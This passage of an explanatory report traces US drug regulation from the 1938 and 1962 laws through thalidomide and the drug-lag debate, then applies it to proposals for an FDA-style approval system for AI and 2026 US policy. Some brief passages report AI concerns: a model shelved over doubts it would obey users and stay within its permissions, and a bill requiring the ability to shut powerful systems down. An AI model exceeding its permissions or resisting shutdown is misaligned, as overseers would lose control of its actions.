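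According to Hooper and Henderson, Kennedy went from opposing the bill to calling it too weak within a few weeks. Kefauver reintroduced it with new provisions that the FDA had drafted to prevent another thalidomide disaster, according to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* (2012). Both houses passed it unanimously on 2 October, and Kennedy signed it on 10 October.

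Public anger seems to have mattered much more than in 1938, when few people had heard of that year's bill. The anger came partly from the disaster and partly from the efforts of a senator with a stalled bill, who saw how to use the story and had an American heroine to put at the centre of it.

### What the 1962 law required

The law's formal name is the U.S. Congress' *Drug Amendments of 1962* (1962), though most people call it the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, after Kefauver and his co-sponsor in the House, Oren Harris. It changed the 1938 Act in these main ways:

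| Matter | Before 1962 | Under the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that a drug works | Not required | Substantial evidence required |
| FDA misses its deadline | Drug may go on sale | Drug stays off the market |
| Trials on people | Few conditions beyond labelling | Government may require animal tests, signed agreements and records |
| Patients' consent | No rule | Required, with exceptions |
| Harm from approved drugs | No general duty to report | Company must keep records and report as the government prescribes |
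| Advertising of prescription drugs | Federal Trade Commission | FDA |

The requirement of substantial evidence from adequate and well-controlled investigations is still in force. Congress did not mention randomisation or placebos, but according to Swann, the FDA came to interpret the phrase as calling for randomised, double-blind trials, in which chance decides who gets the drug and neither patients nor doctors know who received it. The agency also had to re-examine the drugs it had cleared since 1938 on safety alone.

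The law gave the government 180 days to either approve an application or offer the company a hearing, unless the two agreed on a longer period. It also ended automatic approval when the government did not respond, which mattered more than the extra time.

The law let the government require reports of animal tests before anyone gave a new drug to a person. The government could also require the company to keep records of the trials, report the results, and get a signed promise from each investigator. The investigator would promise to supervise the patients personally, or through staff who answered to the investigator, and not to pass the drug to other doctors. The FDA put these conditions into regulations in 1963. Kelsey thought the greatest change was that companies now had to show the agency their evidence before they began human tests.

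The 1962 law required investigators to tell patients that a drug was experimental and obtain their consent, except where they considered this "not feasible or, in their professional judgment, contrary to the best interests" of the patient. Congress added the rule at the last minute, after Senator Jacob Javits of New York asked whether people knew they were getting experimental drugs. The second exception was broad because it let the doctor running an experiment decide that a patient was better off not knowing about it.

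Kelsey recalls that before the 1962 law, withdrawing a drug from sale was a tedious procedure, which was one reason to settle every doubt before approval. Congress added the emergency power, still in force, to suspend an approval immediately, and made it easier to withdraw a drug on new evidence. The law also classed a drug as adulterated if its factory did not follow current good manufacturing practice, gave the FDA access to more factory records, and required it to inspect factories regularly.

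### Would the new rules have stopped thalidomide?

Hooper and Henderson find it ironic that a safety disaster produced a rule about effectiveness, and the facts support them. The grounds for refusing an unsafe drug were nearly the same in 1962 as in 1938, and Kelsey had already used them successfully. The new effectiveness standard would not have been much of an obstacle to thalidomide either. According to MDDUS's *Saving Marilyn*, Louis Lasagna, a prominent advocate of controlled trials, had published a randomised, placebo-controlled trial of thalidomide in 1960, and Merrell brought him to a meeting with Kelsey the next year to argue its case. A more carefully prepared application could probably have proved that the drug put people to sleep.

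The effectiveness rule also mattered for safety, though. Before 1962, the FDA had sometimes treated a drug's lack of benefit as a safety problem. Junod describes how the agency kept worthless treatments for cancer and diabetes off the market by calling them unsafe, because a patient who relied on one might go without a treatment that worked. The new law made this judgment explicit and extended it to every new drug. It also raised the standard of evidence generally, and poor evidence had been Kelsey's first objection.

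This harm would have been hard to detect even in better trials. If the American tablets caused ten affected births among 207 to 600 pregnant women, the risk was between about one in 20 and one in 60. At that risk, a trial that included ten pregnant women would have had no affected births between 60% and 85% of the time. The true risk was probably higher, since the FDA missed some cases, and it was certainly higher for women who took the drug in the critical weeks. But few trials would have included even ten such women. According to WETA, the FDA kept women of child-bearing age out of most trials after thalidomide. This protected them but made trials even less likely to reveal a danger to the fetus.

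Tests on pregnant animals were more promising. According to *The History of Thalidomide*, nobody gave the drug to pregnant animals before it came into use. Hooper and Henderson quote two drug researchers who doubt that the 1962 rules would have led to the right test, because the strain of rodent that would have shown the damage was not in common use. Vargesson notes that mice are less sensitive to thalidomide than rabbits and monkeys, and that after the disaster drug testing changed to include several species. This change came more from better knowledge of biology than from the 1962 law. The 1938 Act already required "all methods reasonably applicable" to show that a drug was safe, so the FDA could demand such tests once scientists understood the need for them.

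The provisions on trials fit what happened in America far better. Merrell had supplied 1,000 doctors with thalidomide without telling the FDA, some of those doctors had passed tablets to others, few had kept good records, and many patients had not known what they were taking. The new rules addressed each of these failures. They would not have revealed that thalidomide was dangerous, but they would probably have greatly reduced the number of women exposed to it and made the remaining tablets much easier to find. Kefauver's 1961 bill had already proposed stronger FDA control over drug studies, so the disaster was not the only origin of these rules, though the consent rule is the one most clearly linked to it.

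The 1962 law also ended automatic approval. Merrell's application had come up against the 60-day limit several times, and thalidomide could have gone on sale if the FDA had failed to send one of its letters in time. The duty to report harms is less relevant to thalidomide, because it applied mainly to drugs that the FDA had already approved. But the new rules for trials would have made it harder for a company in Merrell's position to stay silent about nerve damage. Kelsey says they required companies to report alarming side effects immediately.

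The law's proof-of-effectiveness requirement and its control of advertising came from the hearings. Both had good arguments behind them, since people were paying for drugs that did not work, but neither had much to do with the birth defects thalidomide caused. In 1938 a disaster had led Congress to add premarket review to a bill about other things, whereas in 1962 the main new requirement was already in the bill and the disaster persuaded Congress to pass it.

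### Britain and West Germany

Neither Britain nor West Germany had a general law that required companies to submit evidence before selling a new drug. Grünenthal sold thalidomide in West Germany without a prescription until nerve damage led to restrictions. According to *The organization, weaknesses, and challenges of the control of thalidomide in Brazil*, the Distillers company sold it in Britain from 1958 and promoted its apparent lack of toxicity, especially to pregnant women. More than 2,500 babies were affected in Germany, which had less than a third of the American population, according to WETA. Several hundred affected children survived in Britain.

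The 1938 Act explains only part of the difference. Canada had approved thalidomide by the time of Kelsey's review, according to Clarke in *50 Years*, and children were injured there too. An approval system gave officials the chance to stop the drug, but a reviewer still had to read the file and decide that testimonials were not enough evidence.

Britain and West Germany, which had more victims than the United States, were slower to pass binding laws. Britain set up a Committee on the Safety of Drugs in 1963, but it had no legal power, so it relied on a promise by the industry's trade associations that their members would not test or sell new drugs against its advice. Parliament introduced compulsory licensing in the Medicines Act of 1968, which took effect in 1971. West Germany had passed its first national medicines law in 1961, while thalidomide was still on sale, but the law only required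 companies to register their drugs. The country tightened its testing requirements in 1964 but did not require full proof of safety and effectiveness until a 1976 law took effect in 1978.

Thalidomide did far more harm in West Germany than in the United States, but the United States legislated sooner, probably because it had less to build. It already had an agency whose staff reviewed drug applications, and a law that Congress could strengthen by rewriting a few sections. After three years of hearings, Senator Kefauver also had a bill and was looking for a way to get it passed.

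## What the drug laws achieved and what they cost

There are two kinds of evidence on whether the 1962 law was worthwhile. The law made the FDA re-examine drugs that had reached the market on proof of safety alone, which gave an idea of how many of them worked. The number of new drugs also fell steeply in the years around its passage, and economists tried to estimate how much of the fall the law had caused and how much it had harmed patients. The 1938 law is harder to assess because nobody can count the dangerous drugs that companies never tried to sell.

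### The Drug Efficacy Study

About 4,000 of the drugs that the FDA had cleared between 1938 and 1962 remained on the market. In 1966 the agency hired the National Academy of Sciences to judge whether they worked. According to the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*, 30 six-expert panels reviewed the companies' evidence for about 3,400 formulations with 16,000 approved uses. By 1969 the panels had found 12% of the drugs effective for everything their makers claimed. They rated 40% of the uses less than effective.

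The FDA then had to turn these ratings into final decisions, which often meant collecting more data or fighting companies in court. By 1984 it had finished 98% of the work and concluded that about a third of the drugs were ineffective. A drug counted as ineffective if it lacked substantial evidence of a benefit, even if nobody had proved it useless. For several kinds of heart drug, there were no well-designed controlled trials. Some of the rejected drugs may have helped people, but patients had paid for them for years without good evidence that they worked.

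Removing a drug was much harder than refusing one. The antibiotic Panalba was one of Upjohn's most popular products, and the Academy's reviewers considered it hazardous. When the FDA moved to withdraw it, Upjohn sued in its home city of Kalamazoo, according to Mintz (1969). The FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* lists a final decision on a group of hormone tablets from May 2026, almost 64 years after Congress ordered the review. A few cases are still open, and the drugs can stay on sale until the FDA decides. These delays are one of the better arguments for review before sale, since a company with a profitable product has a strong incentive to prolong the process.

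### Diethylene glycol after 1937

The United States has had no mass poisoning comparable to Elixir Sulfanilamide since 1937, but the solvent in that drug has gone on killing people in countries with weaker control of medicines. In Bangladesh in the early 1990s, doctors linked it to the deaths of more than 200 children who had developed kidney failure, many of them after taking paracetamol syrup. In Panama in 2006, a government laboratory mistook it for glycerine and used it in cough syrup, and many people died. In 2022, investigators linked contaminated syrups from India to the deaths of about 70 children in The Gambia.

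This is evidence in favour of American drug control as a whole, but weaker evidence for premarket approval. In 1937 the recipe itself was poisonous, and a reviewer could have seen that by reading it. In the later cases the recipe was usually harmless, and the poison came from a mislabelled or contaminated ingredient. Factory inspections and tests of raw materials are the main protection against that.

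### Evidence that companies would not otherwise produce

In *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, Seidman explains why an unregulated market may produce too little evidence about drugs. Patients leave the choice to their doctor, who doesn't pay for the drug or take it. The doctor can't learn much from a handful of patients without a controlled trial, and so relies on the manufacturer, which has little incentive to provide complete information. Seidman observes that drug companies made broader claims and gave fewer warnings in Latin America, where the rules were looser, than in the United States.

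The approval system requires companies to provide evidence about a drug before they can sell it. Seidman cites the paperwork that one company, Parke-Davis, submitted for various drugs, which ran to 27 pages in 1938, 430 in 1958 and about 72,000 in 1968. Page counts are a poor measure of knowledge, but controlled trials did replace testimonials over this period. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies, argues that the FDA's demands created a field of expertise. It adds that the agency publishes its own analyses, which sometimes contradict the drug companies'.

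Carpenter (2024) says in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that whether the extra testing is good depends partly on how much the results benefit the public. A failed trial that teaches other companies and doctors to avoid a whole class of drugs may be worth far more to society than to the company that paid for it.

### Peltzman's estimate

This testing costs money, and a company may drop a drug that can't earn it back. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, the economist Peltzman (1973) tried to measure what patients lost as a result. He counted new chemical entities, which are drugs based on a single chemical that nobody had sold before. Companies introduced about 41 a year from 1951 to 1962 but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970.

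To estimate how much of the fall the 1962 law had caused, Peltzman built a statistical model on data from 1948 to 1962. It predicted the number of new drugs from the size of the prescription market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already introduced. The model fitted earlier changes well, including a drop from 63 new drugs in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Projected forward, it predicted 41 new drugs a year. The actual number was 25 a year lower, and Peltzman attributed the entire shortfall to the law.

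He then estimated the value of the missing drugs using consumer surplus, the amount by which a product's value to buyers exceeds its price. From prices and market shares, he calculated that each year's new drugs gave buyers a surplus of $51.9 million a year before the law and $9.9 million a year afterwards. The $42 million difference recurs because people can use a drug for many years. At a discount rate of 10%, a permanent loss of $42 million a year is equivalent to a single loss of $420 million ($42 million ÷ 0.10) for each year's new drugs.

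The law could still have been worthwhile if most of the missing drugs were useless. Peltzman reasoned that doctors would abandon a useless drug as they gained experience with it, so he checked whether sales of new drugs fell over time. New chemical entities from 1960 to 1962 had an average of 8.3% of their markets after one year and the same share after four. He took this to mean that people had wasted little money on drugs that didn't work.

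In his final estimate, patients lost $300 million to $400 million a year from reduced innovation and about $50 million from weaker price competition. On pessimistic assumptions about how doctors prescribe, the law saved patients at most $100 million to $150 million on useless drugs, and he thought the true saving was less than half of that. Overall, the law had the same effect as a 5 to 10% tax on prescriptions.

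### How well the estimate holds up

The law probably did not cause the whole decline. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas point out in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* that Peltzman's model leaves out changes on the supply side. Chemists may have used up the easiest discoveries, and safety tests were becoming more sophisticated and expensive anyway. Thalidomide had also made doctors and companies more cautious, independently of the law.

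The study compared the United States with Britain, which had a very different regulatory system. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs discovered per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the American number would have fallen threefold anyway, the law reduced it by a further factor of about two. A fuller analysis in the study implied that the law had made a new drug 2.3 times as expensive to develop. The study had only two years of British data from before the law. British companies also developed drugs for the American market, so the law probably slowed them too, which would make the estimate too low.

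Peltzman's claim that the lost drugs were mostly good ones is more doubtful. At Senate hearings in 1973, FDA officials said that the number of truly important new drugs had stayed about the same. Peltzman later replied that an unpublished version of the agency's own list showed a significant change, and Grabowski and colleagues report that most academic lists showed a decline. But Senator Gaylord Nelson, who led the hearings, questioned whether sales were a good guide to a drug's worth. He cited a drug that doctors often prescribed even though most experts thought they should rarely use it.

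The Drug Efficacy Study supports Nelson on this point. If doctors could recognise a useless drug within four years, the panels should not have found so many useless ones that had been on the market for longer. The panels and Peltzman reached different results partly because they looked at different products. His main estimate covers only new chemical entities, which made up about 12% of new drug products before the law. Most of the others were combinations of existing drugs, and the American Medical Association's experts were very critical of these combinations.

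The new chemical entities may also have improved. Peltzman put a drug in his lowest group if the Association's evaluations gave any serious reason to doubt that it worked. That group contained 8 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 but only 2 of 94 from 1964–70. The numbers are small, and he did not think the evidence was strong enough to show that the law had screened out bad drugs selectively. Overall, the law probably got rid of many worthless products, most of them combinations, and also deprived patients of some valuable new drugs.

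### The drug lag

Other critics looked for particular drugs that Americans had to wait for. William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, compared the drugs introduced in Britain and the United States from 1962 to 1971 and found that the United States was well behind. He reviewed the medical evidence on most of these drugs and surveyed doctors in both countries. According to Seidman, Wardell concluded that the United States had lost more than it had gained by being more cautious than Britain.

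One of Wardell's examples was nitrazepam, a relatively safe sleeping pill that reached the United States five years after Britain. Econlib reports his estimate that more than 3,700 Americans may have died from less safe alternatives because of the delay. Merrell had made much the same argument for thalidomide. Wardell may well have been right about nitrazepam, but a regulator can't tell a drug like nitrazepam from one like thalidomide just by comparing each with a dangerous older drug.

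In 1973 the FDA denied that Americans were missing any significant drug that was known to be safe and effective. Seidman calls this close to a tautology, because the agency itself decided which drugs counted as "known to be safe and effective". Critics named two heart drugs, practolol and oxprenolol, that suited some asthma patients better than the American alternative. But practolol's maker withdrew it from general use in Britain in the mid-1970s after it had damaged some patients' eyes. A count of missing drugs can therefore overstate the harm of delay if some of those drugs have dangers that are still unknown.

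Management problems also contributed to the lag. FDA staff told Seidman that a single official, who distrusted the companies and thought there were already enough drugs, had the power to block heart drugs. The agency approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972. It then changed its procedures, and in 1974 Wardell told Congress that the agency had improved markedly, although the 1962 law was still in force. According to the Cato Institute, government auditors later attributed most of the delay to poor working practices at the FDA and in the industry.

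### User fees and deadlines

Congress was partly responsible for slow reviews too. Distillations, the Science History Institute's magazine, says Congress failed to fund the extra work after each major drug reform. The available data are crude but suggest the average approval time rose from 7 months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967.

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 made companies pay towards the cost of review. In return, the FDA agreed to meet target dates for its decisions, though a drug still can't go on the market just because the FDA misses one. Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, cites research showing that approval times fell, and a 2008 study by Philipson and colleagues, who found that the reforms had brought large benefits to patients and companies with very little loss of safety.

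A deadline may still push officials to approve a drug before they have settled their doubts. In 2008 Carpenter and two colleagues reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that companies had about five times the odds of later withdrawing a drug for safety reasons if it was approved in the last two months before a deadline. The odds of a later severe warning were about four times those for other drugs. Few drugs are ever withdrawn, so these estimates are imprecise, and FDA staff disputed the data. Both this result and Philipson's could be right, since faster review could be safe on average even if a small group of rushed approvals turned out badly.

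More money alone did not always speed up approvals. Congress introduced fees for generic drugs (copies of drugs whose patents have expired) in 2012, and over the next three years the median approval time rose from 32 to 42 months. Approvals rose from 54 to 73 a month after 2017, when a new FDA head made competition a priority and Congress told the agency to favour drugs with few manufacturers.

### Two kinds of error

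A regulator can approve a bad product or delay a good one, and both mistakes can kill people. The victims of a bad approval are easier to see because they have an unusual injury that can be traced to a drug and to the official who approved it. People who die while a good drug is under review die of their disease, and their families may never hear of the drug.

Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the 1970s, said that the agency could not find a single congressional hearing in its history about a failure to approve a drug, and that there had been so many about approvals that it had not tried to count them. Officials who want to avoid criticism from Congress therefore have a reason to ask for another study before approving a drug.

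However, the Reason Foundation's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a review of Carpenter's history of the FDA, notes that AIDS and cancer patients have campaigned for faster access to drugs and that officials also worry about being blamed for delay. These patients knew that they were ill and which drugs they were waiting for, but most people who lose from a delay know neither.

Delaying a product to test it is worthwhile when the delay prevents more expected deaths than it causes. Suppose a new product has a 95% chance of being safe and saving 1,000 lives a year, and a 5% chance of being harmful and killing 5,000 people before the regulator withdraws it. A perfect test would take a year. Waiting for the test would lose 0.95 × 1,000 = 950 expected lives and prevent 0.05 × 5,000 = 250 expected deaths, so the regulator should allow the product on sale now. If the harmful version would kill 50,000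 people instead, waiting would prevent 2,500 expected deaths, and the regulator should wait. The two choices are equal if the harmful version would kill 19,000.

The length and quality of the test also matter. A perfect test that took only a month would be worthwhile even in the first case, because the delay would lose only about 79 lives. But a year-long test that caught only a third of harmful products would not be worthwhile even in the second case, because it would prevent about 833 deaths while the delay lost 950 lives.

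### The case against an FDA for AI

Critics of an FDA for AI think that most AI models resemble the first case. Delaying a frontier model delays all of its many uses, and a review as long as a drug's could outlast the model's time at the frontier. Mulligan argues that patients waiting for approved treatments turn to potentially unsafe ones outside the FDA's control, and AI users could likewise turn to models that the regulator doesn't cover. Some critics would rely on lawsuits instead. *History of Federal Regulation*, an account hostile to the FDA, points out that plaintiffs successfully sued Massengill for gross negligence over the elixir.

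They also argue that approval would protect incumbents, since a large company can more easily afford the tests and paperwork. Generic drugs show how this can happen. The FDA found that a generic sold for 6% less than the branded drug when it was the only generic approved, but for 48% less when there were two. When the agency began approving generics faster in 2017, the head of Teva, which held the most approvals, said the extra competition would reduce its profits, so the slower approvals had evidently helped the company.

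Some people who favour AI regulation share part of this concern. The AI Now Institute accepts that documentation rules could make development more expensive, and that start-ups may be more reluctant than big companies to disclose information about unfinished products. Carpenter says that approval is easier to run when there are few producers, which could give a regulator a reason to tolerate a concentrated industry. But a rule can burden newcomers without being designed to protect established firms. Even Peltzman found it hard to explain the 1962 law as a disguised cartel. An AI law could exempt small developers, although their models could still be dangerous.

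The main reply to the critics is that some AI harms could be severe or irreversible. Carpenter describes fears of harm to thousands of people, or even to humanity's survival. If those fears are realistic, AI belongs with the second case, where waiting is worthwhile. The calculation also assumed that the regulator could withdraw the product. A developer that has published a model's weights can't recall every copy, so the harm might continue after it was discovered. Lawsuits would be a weak deterrent to very large harms, because a company can't pay more than it owns.

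Peltzman's results are also a limited guide to AI. They mainly concern a rule about whether drugs work. He also assumed that buyers learn from experience, which is little help if the first bad experience is a catastrophe. He acknowledged that his main analysis was inadequate for unusually harmful or beneficial drugs, although he concluded from a separate, more speculative study that including them made the law look worse. Most people who want an FDA for AI are mainly worried about safety, which even *History of Federal Regulation* says "always calls for strong prior assurance".

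Nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability that AI will cause a disaster. If a harmful product would kill 50,000 people and a safe one would save 1,000 a year, waiting a year for a perfect test is worthwhile once the chance of harm exceeds about 2%. Someone who puts the chance at 1% should therefore oppose a wait that someone who puts it at 3% should support, and nobody can currently show which of them is right.

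## Proposals for an FDA for AI and the US review of new models

The idea of an FDA for AI is older than ChatGPT. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2016), the lawyer Andrew Tutt argued that courts would struggle with harm from complex software because even its makers may be unable to predict or explain what it does. He proposed a new federal agency that would classify algorithms by their design, complexity and potential for harm. The agency could require disclosure, restrict the use of algorithms, and keep the most dangerous ones off the market until trials showed they were safe and effective.

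A trial of this kind makes sense for software with one job, such as driving a car. Later proposals had to cover models that do many things. These proposals differ in what a developer would need permission to do, when, from whom, and on what evidence.

### The main proposals

In May 2023, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, suggested several rules to a Senate subcommittee, including "an FDA-like regulatory regime for AI that evaluates large-scale deployment" (quoted by Carpenter and Ezell). The regulator would weigh risks against benefits before release. Marcus also wanted an agency that would monitor products after release and could recall them. He based the requirement for review on the number of users, because he thought somebody should examine a product before a company offered it to 100 million people. Under this test, a developer that used a dangerous model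 only in-house would not have to submit it.

At the same hearing, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked for an agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. Later that year, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a bipartisan framework that included licensing by an independent body, but Congress did not pass it.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, worked out the comparison in more detail in *Safe before sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2023). The paper draws on the FDA's system for high-risk medical devices, such as pacemakers, rather than the one for drugs. Devices are a closer match because many contain software and their makers often change them after approval. The paper proposes several approval gates over an AI model's life. At each gate, the developer would have to prove that the model is safe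 enough to proceed. The regulator would have direct access to the evidence, outside evaluators would check the developer's work, and industry fees would help fund the system.

Stein and Dunlop also consider approval for companies that build products on another company's model. This would bring the review closer to how people use the technology. But as Carpenter and Ezell point out, such companies often have less expertise than the original developer and lack inside information about the model, so their tests may be less rigorous.

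The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) examines the FDA model more than it proposes a design for AI regulation. It attributes the FDA's influence to the agency's control over which products reach the market. It also considers whether AI products work, which most of the other proposals neglect. A regulator concerned only with safety could allow the sale of a model that fails at the tasks customers buy it for. Congress closed that gap for drugs in 1962 by requiring evidence that they work. The case for doing the same in AI is weaker, at least for tasks such as writing software, because customers can often judge the results themselves. It is stronger where they can't, as with a model that screens job applicants or gives medical advice.

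The most detailed plan is Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024), which borrows mainly from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA certifies each new type of aircraft, and Salvador would do something similar for any model whose developer planned to train it with more than a certain amount of computation. The process has these steps:

1. Before training, the developer applies for an authorisation. It describes the model, gives a timetable, estimates how the model's capabilities will grow, and agrees to safety and security measures.
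2. During training, which the regulator monitors, the two sides write a certification basis. This is a list of requirements that the model must meet, and the developer plans experiments to test each one.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks whether the results satisfy the list.
4. If they do, the regulator issues a deployment card, which states the conditions under which the developer may offer the model and what it must do to keep it safe afterwards.

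A list written during training has an advantage over a fixed examination, because nobody can write a complete test for abilities a model does not yet have. Salvador also thinks the number of models would be manageable, because few companies can afford to train them. The largest training run cost about $600,000 in 2017 and more than $100 million by 2024. Carpenter and Ezell are less sure that the number will stay manageable, since more efficient methods could let smaller organisations build powerful models or substantially alter existing ones.

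Salvador cites the FAA's record of two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year. That record worsened in January 2025, when a collision near Washington killed 67 people, although the collision had more to do with the management of crowded airspace than with aircraft design. The Boeing 737 MAX is a more direct warning about certification. The FAA approved it, relying on Boeing's own employees for much of the checking, before two crashes abroad killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

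The plan sets out a procedure, but nobody has yet written the standard that a model would have to meet, which is the hardest part. Salvador lists the need for a complete set of requirements, and for reliable experiments to test them, among the main obstacles. The first recommendations are that researchers improve evaluations and that policymakers begin to define when a model is ready for deployment.

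Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, called for an FDA-style approval system in October 2026, as Shibu (2026) reported in *He Helped Create Modern AI*. He said on a podcast that a drug company has to convince the FDA before it can sell anything, which takes around a billion dollars' worth of work, and that AI companies should face at least that requirement. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), linked the remarks to OpenAI's decision to shelve a new model because of doubts that it would obey users and stay within its permissions.

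The idea came up at a closed briefing for US senators that Hinton attended, according to 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026). He came away slightly more optimistic but noted that the senators who turned up were the ones already concerned about AI. He guessed there might be only a year or two before the situation became much worse. He did not say what a company would have to show.

| Proposal | What needs approval | When | Who decides | Evidence |
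|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutt | The most dangerous algorithms | Before sale | New federal agency | Trials of safety and effectiveness |
| Marcus | AI for large-scale use | Before wide release | FDA-like agency | Review of risks and benefits |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | General-purpose models, perhaps also products built on them | At several gates | Regulator with direct access to evidence | Developer's evidence and outside evaluations |
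| Salvador | Models above a computation threshold | Before training and before release | Regulator modelled on the FAA | Experiments for each agreed requirement |
| Hinton | New AI products | Before release | Regulator | Company's proof of safety |

All of these proposals would move at least part of the burden of proof to the developer, but they differ on when that burden should apply. A regulator that waits until release can examine a finished model, while one that steps in before training can address dangers that arise during development but has to rely on predictions of what the model will be able to do. Most proposals are vaguest about the evidence required, although drug approval depends on evidence more than on anything else.

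### Carpenter and Ezell's verdict

Carpenter and Ezell suggest that the conditions for effective approval regulation may not exist yet in AI but could in future. A regulator must be able to say which products and companies the rule covers, see the tests and trust their results, and stop companies from working outside the system.

They think the most serious obstacles are enforcement and, perhaps most important, the lack of established signs that a model could cause a catastrophe. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and the examiners see hundreds or even thousands of figures on each bank every quarter. No comparable body of inspectors watches AI developers, who have reasons to keep information about their models private.

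Carpenter and Ezell think this could change, partly because of the history of drug regulation. It took most of a century to develop and drew on advances in pharmacology and statistics made outside the FDA. European drug rules were once looser than American ones but moved towards the American approach, although many people had expected competition to lower standards. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that regulators could likewise use lighter rules for AI, such as registration and reporting, to learn what to test for before they get the power to refuse a model.

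They acknowledge that this path has a serious weakness. If the worst risks are real, one could materialise before the regulator has learned enough, and there might be no recovery. Congress could learn from the elixir and thalidomide disasters because neither was large enough to prevent it from trying again. Drug regulators also took decades to build their system, which will do little to reassure someone who shares Hinton's estimate of a year or two.

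### The executive order of June 2026

By 2026, the US government had begun testing frontier models before release, but only with the developers' agreement. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department signed agreements with several developers to have its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models. The White House became more interested because of Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company restricted access to it. In May, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, spoke of releasing such models only after they had been proven safe, "just like an FDA drug".

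The order officials drafted was much milder. A developer could ask the government whether its model was a "covered frontier model", a category that would depend on classified tests led by the National Security Agency. The developer could then give officials and selected partners access before release, so that they could find and patch weaknesses the model might help attackers exploit. The draft allowed 90 days for this. It also ruled out a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

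The draft thus gave officials a head start but no power to refuse a model at the end of it. Even so, it met strong resistance. Trump invited the leaders of five large AI companies to a signing ceremony on 21 May, but cancelled it about three hours before it was due to begin, when some executives were already on their way. He said he did not want to do anything to get in the way of America's lead over China. Frazier and Rozenshtein recount that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned him that morning. Sacks reportedly passed on the industry's fear that a voluntary review could become a licensing system in practice.

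Some objections were more practical. Developers had recently released six models in three months, so with a 90-day window CAISI might have had to examine all six at once. A developer that took part would also release its model later than a rival that did not. But the president's supporters were divided, and days before the ceremony Steve Bannon and more than 60 others on the populist right had asked him to make tests compulsory.

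Frazier and Rozenshtein thought that the threat to computer security justified the delay. They also argued that dropping the order would not keep the government out of AI. Officials would still seek access to models, but through private contacts and on terms they made up case by case. If a serious attack occurred, they would have to improvise and would probably do it badly.

Trump signed a version of the order on 2 June. It cut the window from 90 days to at most 30 and kept its statement that the order did not create a licensing requirement. By comparison, the FDA has 30 days to object to a drug's first human trial alone.

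### Is the US already licensing models?

Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models by using export controls, which normally restrict what American companies may supply to foreigners. The models became available again on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

In October 2026, Lawfare, a website on law and national security, published *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an analysis that treats the administration's system as licensing in practice. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) similarly write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. This view is plausible because a developer that has watched the government take a competitor's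 best models off the market has a strong incentive to accept a voluntary review and wait until officials are content.

Sacks denies that the administration has created a licensing system, and the text of the order supports him. The order does not require developers to apply for anything, and it does not make an unreviewed model illegal. The June withdrawal was also based on a separate power, which the government could have used without the order.

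The current arrangement has something like a veto but, unlike the drug system, has no compulsory tests whose results decide the outcome. A drug's sponsor knows what to submit and on what grounds the FDA may refuse it, whereas AI developers have no such guide. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Frazier and Rozenshtein quote Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, who had described government access without settled rules as "opaque and essentially lawless".

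The word "licensing" fairly describes the pressure on companies, but it makes the system sound more orderly than it is. An informal veto may be worse for developers than a formal one because it is harder to satisfy and challenge. It may also protect the public less, since officials can allow a dangerous model to be released without having to explain what evidence convinced them.

The White House has kept adding demands without new legislation. Hashim and colleagues report that its SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

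### The first bills

Congress was working on its own rules when Trump signed the order. Two days later, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

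On 23 July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill drawn from the proposed Great American AI Act, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The FRONTIER Act would require risk-management plans, independent audits and reports of serious incidents, with duties that depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

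Another bill introduced that day, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow them down, suspend them or shut them off, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). This resembles a recall power more than premarket approval. It would be useful only while the developer still controlled the system.

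Committees cleared 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senate negotiators were meanwhile discussing a stronger draft that would have let the government block unsafe models and given AI companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harm (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Like the House draft of June, it would have overridden state AI laws.

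### Anthropic's draft and Amodei's principles

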